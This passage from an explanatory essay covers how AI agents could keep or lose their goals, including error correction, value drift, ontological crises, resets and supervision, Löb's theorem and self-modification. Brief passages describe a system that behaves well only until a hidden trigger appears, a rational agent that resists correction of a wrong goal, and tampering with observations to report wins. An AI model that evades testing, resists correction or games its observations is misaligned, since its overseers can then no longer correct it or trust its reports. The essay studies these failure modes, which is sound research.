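Suppose an agent stores its goal as 1,000 bits, and each stored bit has a 1 percent chance of flipping in any year. Once a year, the agent compares all its copies and sets every bit to the value that most of them have. With three copies, the majority is wrong about a bit only if at least two copies flip in the same year, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent. Further copies help enormously:

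| Copies | Chance per year that the majority is wrong about a bit | Chance that any of the 1,000 bits changes in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 0.03% | Almost 100% |
| 11 | 4 × 10^−10 | 36% |
| 21 | 3 × 10^−17 | 0.000003% |

The agent has to keep repairing its 21 copies. If it waited 50 years before comparing them, the majority value would be wrong for roughly 4 percent of the bits.

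Error-correcting codes store chosen combinations of bits instead of whole copies, which takes much less space. At an error rate of 1 percent, the theoretical minimum storage for a very long message is only about 9 percent more than the message itself.

An agent also has to calculate with its goal, and a calculation can go wrong at any step. The agent can repeat each part of the calculation and take a vote, as in the million-step Towers of Hanoi experiment, but with different hardware for each run. The number of runs of each part has to grow only with the logarithm of w, the number of operations in the calculation, so the total work is proportional to w log w. If a calculation grows from 10^9 to 10^18 operations, the agent has to run each part only about twice as many times.

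These methods rely on digital storage and mostly independent errors. Copies on the same computer can all be lost at once, for example if a meteor hits it. Forethought therefore recommends keeping copies in many places, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

A short description of a goal may be too vague to follow, even if it survives unchanged. For example, nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they would have thought of modern technology. An institution could instead store a whole mind, either a digital copy of a human brain or an AI system that has learned the goal in detail, and question it when new cases come up.

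### Changes that come from learning

Error correction protects an agent from accidental changes to its data but, as Forethought acknowledges, it doesn't prevent changes that come from processing data correctly. An agent has to learn new facts and adjust its habits to be competent. If its goal is a separate piece of code, learning may leave it unchanged. But people's values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, which experience can shift. If AI systems are similar, they can drift from their goals without any hardware error, as language models have already done in short experiments.

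An agent can change its behaviour without its goal drifting. A gardener who stops using a spray after learning that it kills the bees that pollinate the pear tree still wants pears. To check for drift, Forethought suggests giving an earlier version of the agent an accurate summary of the later version's reasoning. If the earlier version is confident that the reasoning breaks a rule it never wanted broken, the goal has probably drifted. Another warning sign is a conclusion that depends on something the agent considers irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

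Learning can also change the concepts that define a goal. In 2011 Peter de Blanc described ontological crises, which occur when an agent adopts a new model of the world and its goal is not well defined in that model. Suppose a gardener values a healthy tree at 10 and a diseased one at 4, then learns that some healthy-looking trees carry a dormant virus. The original goal does not define a value for these trees.

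De Blanc suggested translating the goal by matching states in the new model to states in the old one that behave similarly. Suppose healthy trees bear well in 90 percent of years, diseased trees in 20 percent, and trees with the dormant virus in 55 percent. A tree with the virus behaves like an even mixture of the other two, so a simple version of this method assigns it the average of their values, which is 7.

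Matching past behaviour doesn't show how to apply a goal to a new case if two interpretations of the goal have always agreed until now. A gardener who has only seen ordinary pears may have to decide whether a hybrid that tastes like a pear counts as one. Judging by taste and judging by ancestry would have given the same answer for every earlier fruit, so even a perfect copy of the original goal may not determine which test to use.

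### Resets, votes and supervision

Forethought proposes limiting drift by giving the most power to AI systems that have had little chance to change. When an institution faces an unclear or important decision, it can start a fresh copy of the original system, tell it only what it needs to know, and ask for a judgement. It can also start several copies, present the evidence to each in a different order, and let them discuss the case. It can often reset systems that do routine work to a thoroughly tested state. When a task requires years of accumulated knowledge, less experienced systems can supervise the more experienced ones and block catastrophic actions.

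Voting among several systems can protect a goal against random drift. If each of 21 systems has an independent 10 percent chance of having drifted, the chance that a majority have drifted is about 1 in 700,000. But if they all accept the same argument for a new goal, the vote will confirm that goal.

Testing has limits too. An AI system could plan to behave well only until it sees the factors of a particular enormous number. Testers who can't factor the number can't create that situation, but they may be able to find the plan by examining the system's internal workings.

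The main drawback of these remedies is that they restrict learning, which can make the preserved goal harder to achieve. A gardener who returned every winter to the state of mind of year one would still want pears, but would forget why a branch had to be cut in year two. The fresh judge must learn about a changed world before it can judge anything, and that learning may change the judge. A very cautious institution could avoid unsettling arguments or halt philosophical and technological progress, but if it stopped developing too early, it might be unable to leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

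### How long a goal could last

Small risks add up over long periods. A goal has an even chance of lasting 300 years if the risk of losing it is about 0.23 percent a year. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk has to be below 7 in 10 million a year, and for a trillion years, below 7 in 10 trillion. Nobody could confirm such low rates by watching an institution for a few centuries. However, the risk could fall over time as an institution learned from its mistakes and spread to other solar systems.

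Forethought cites Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or permanent collapse. At that rate, a civilisation has an even chance of surviving for about 690,000 years. AI systems could last longer because they could survive disasters that people might not, such as by running on nuclear power while dust blocked out the Sun.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident that stability could last for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation that accepts complete stagnation can avoid most causes of drift. They consider the storage argument solid but are less sure that AI systems would stay motivated. They know of no convincing objection to total stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for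 a trillion years.

This conclusion holds only if someone first builds AI systems with the intended goal and the institution is powerful enough to defeat any rival. A single agent with little memory can use few of the same safeguards. But a 300-year forest project requires far less stability, and some universities and religious orders have kept recognisable aims for longer than that.

### Whether an agent would change its own goal

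An agent that can rewrite its own program could also change its goal deliberately. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that discovers a command that sets its utility to the maximum in every situation. Whether the program uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

Suppose a gardener expects a crop worth 6 and could take a pill that makes any tree, even a dead one, seem worth 10. After taking it, the gardener would neglect the tree and get a crop worth 1.

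| How the gardener evaluates the future | Value of taking the pill | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the goal held at that time | 10 | 6 | Takes it |
| By the present goal, without foreseeing the neglect | 6 | 6 | Either |
| By the present goal, foreseeing the neglect | 1 | 6 | Refuses |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a perfectly rational agent makes only harmless changes to itself if it foresees their effects and judges them by its present goal. It may rewrite itself to run faster, but every later version will act as well by the original goal as the first version would have, so the designer doesn't have to penalize self-modification.

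The result implies that such an agent would resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong goal. If its utility function was supposed to change as it learned what people want, it would have a reason to stop learning. The theorem also does not rule out the agent tampering with its observations, for instance by altering the chessboard software to report wins.

### Trusting a successor

To foresee the effects of a rewrite, an agent has to judge its successor's general way of reasoning. It usually can't predict each decision, because a successor whose every move it could predict would hardly be more capable. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed why judging a successor's reasoning is difficult for an agent that acts only on proofs, a problem they called the Löbian obstacle.

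Suppose a gardening program acts only when it has proved that an action won't harm the tree, and it is considering a successor with the same rule and axioms. The program can prove that its successor will act only on proofs of safety. To conclude that those actions will be safe, it must also accept that whatever its successor proves is true. Since both use the same axioms, the program would have to accept that anything it can prove is true.

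Löb's theorem shows that a consistent proof system can't trust all its own proofs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) summarizes the theorem as saying that a proof system that trusts itself about a statement can immediately prove that statement. Let φ be any statement, and suppose the system trusts itself about φ, meaning it can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true". Construct a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then φ is true". From a proof of L, the system could also prove that L is provable, and together these give φ. So if L is provable, φ is provable too, and by the system's trust in itself, φ is true. This is what L means, so the system has proved L. It can therefore prove φ, even if φ is false, which means that a system that trusted all its own proofs could prove that 0 = 1.

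The same problem affects standard logical models of knowledge and belief. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several logics that economists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model agents become inconsistent once the agents can reason about self-referential sentences. The paper constructs two alternatives that avoid this inconsistency.

An agent can avoid the obstacle by giving each successor a proof system that can prove slightly less than its own. In a sequence of proof systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each system after T₀ includes the assumption that the previous one proves only truths. An agent that uses T₄₁₆ can therefore trust a successor that uses T₄₁₅. This could be enough for a program that rewrites itself every week for eight years, but an agent with no end date would eventually run out of systems.

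Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found ways for agents of equal strength to trust each other, but these have strange side effects. In one version, the agents must believe that the standard axioms of set theory are contradictory. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

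The Löbian obstacle applies equally to every goal, so it doesn't create the kind of difference between goals that Yudkowsky said would count against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis.

### The procrastination paradox

Too much trust between versions of an agent can also keep it from ever reaching its goal. Suppose an agent has to press a button at least once, on any day it likes, and puts this off only if it can prove that a later version will press the button. If the agent fully trusts tomorrow's version, it can reason that tomorrow's version will either press the button or correctly prove that a later one will. The agent concludes that the button will be pressed in either case, so it does nothing today. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

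A deadline removes this procrastination paradox. If day 10 is the last chance to press the button, the agent's version on that day has to press it because it can't rely on a later one. Earlier versions can then safely wait. The procrastinating agent and the agent that works forever to earn a longer holiday both fail because their horizons have no end.

### Trust without proof

Bounded agents usually act on probabilities instead of proofs, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning in the same way. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport use this difference in *Understanding Trust* (2025) to study when an agent that maximises expected utility will trust its later self, meaning that the agent would not prefer to modify its later self if it could.

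An agent that chooses its whole policy at the start never gains by modifying itself if rewards depend only on its outward behaviour, because it could have included the same behaviour in its original policy. But a bounded agent can't choose a policy for every contingency at once, as Savage pointed out.

An agent that chooses one response at a time can have a reason to change itself. Suppose it chooses twice between a red and a green button, and someone erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it chose red the first time, red is worth 0.8 × 5 = $4 on average and green only 0.2 × 10 = $2. It therefore chooses red, whereas an agent that planned both choices together would choose green twice and get $10.

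Demski and colleagues prove that an agent choosing one response at a time can trust itself without predicting its later choices, but only under strong assumptions. Each modification may change just one response, and the agent must estimate how good its best later choice will be as accurately as if it already knew that choice. They compare the second assumption to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it.

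How agents with limited computation could trust themselves is an open question. One hope is to build on logical induction, but a logical inductor's early beliefs are almost arbitrary, so an agent shouldn't commit itself to whatever seems best at the start.

### How imperfect choices can destroy a goal

Even an agent that understands its successors can choose the wrong ones. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens to Everitt and colleagues' result when the agent isn't perfectly rational. In its model, the agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 at every step and discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, so its total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ).

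Suppose the agent's initial choice can be worth up to ε less than the best one. By step t, it may have modified itself so badly that its expected loss from then on is as large as

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

This loss grows exponentially until it reaches its maximum. With a γ of 0.99, a reward 416 steps away counts for only 1.5 percent of its full value at the start, so an agent that chooses slightly carelessly may accept a rewrite that does great damage later. In the worst case for an ε of 0.1, the agent acts perfectly for 688 steps and does nothing useful after that, yet its loss measured from the start is only 0.1 out of a possible 100.

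Other imperfections don't grow in this way. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, slightly wrong beliefs or too steep a discount rate still chooses perfectly by its own standards, so it has no reason to accept a rewrite that is worse by those standards. Here are the upper limits on its loss, out of 100, when the correct discount factor is 0.99:

| Imperfection | At the start | After 416 steps | After 700 steps |
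|---|---|---|---|
| Choices up to 0.1 worse than the best | 0.1 | 6.5 | 100 |
| Utility wrong by up to 0.01 per step | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Probabilities wrong by up to 0.1 percentage points | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99 | 87 | 87 | 87 |

A loss can be severe even if it stays constant over time. For example, an agent that discounts future rewards too steeply may lose most of the available value from the first step, whether or not it can modify itself.

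These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that typical agents will deteriorate so badly. They assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and that nobody corrects it. They compare it with an agent that can't modify itself and stays equally careful at every step. A self-modifying agent may not stay as careful, because a bad early choice can install a program that makes all the later choices badly.

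The exponential growth comes from discounting. Tětek and colleagues leave the case of an agent with a fixed deadline and no discounting to future research, but their argument implies that such an agent's expected loss never exceeds ε. For example, a gardener who cares fully about the crop in year eight has no reason to treat damage in year seven as negligible.

Limited computation can make this protection hard to keep. As Tětek and colleagues note, designers may introduce discounting only because planning for the distant future is intractable, and an agent with a poor model often plans better with a shorter horizon. But if the agent also uses that horizon to decide how to rewrite itself, it may overlook later damage. With a planning discount factor of 0.9 and an initial error of the same relative size, the worst-case loss becomes total after 66 steps instead of 688. An agent can therefore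 have good reason to plan daily actions over a short horizon but still need a much longer one for decisions about changing itself.
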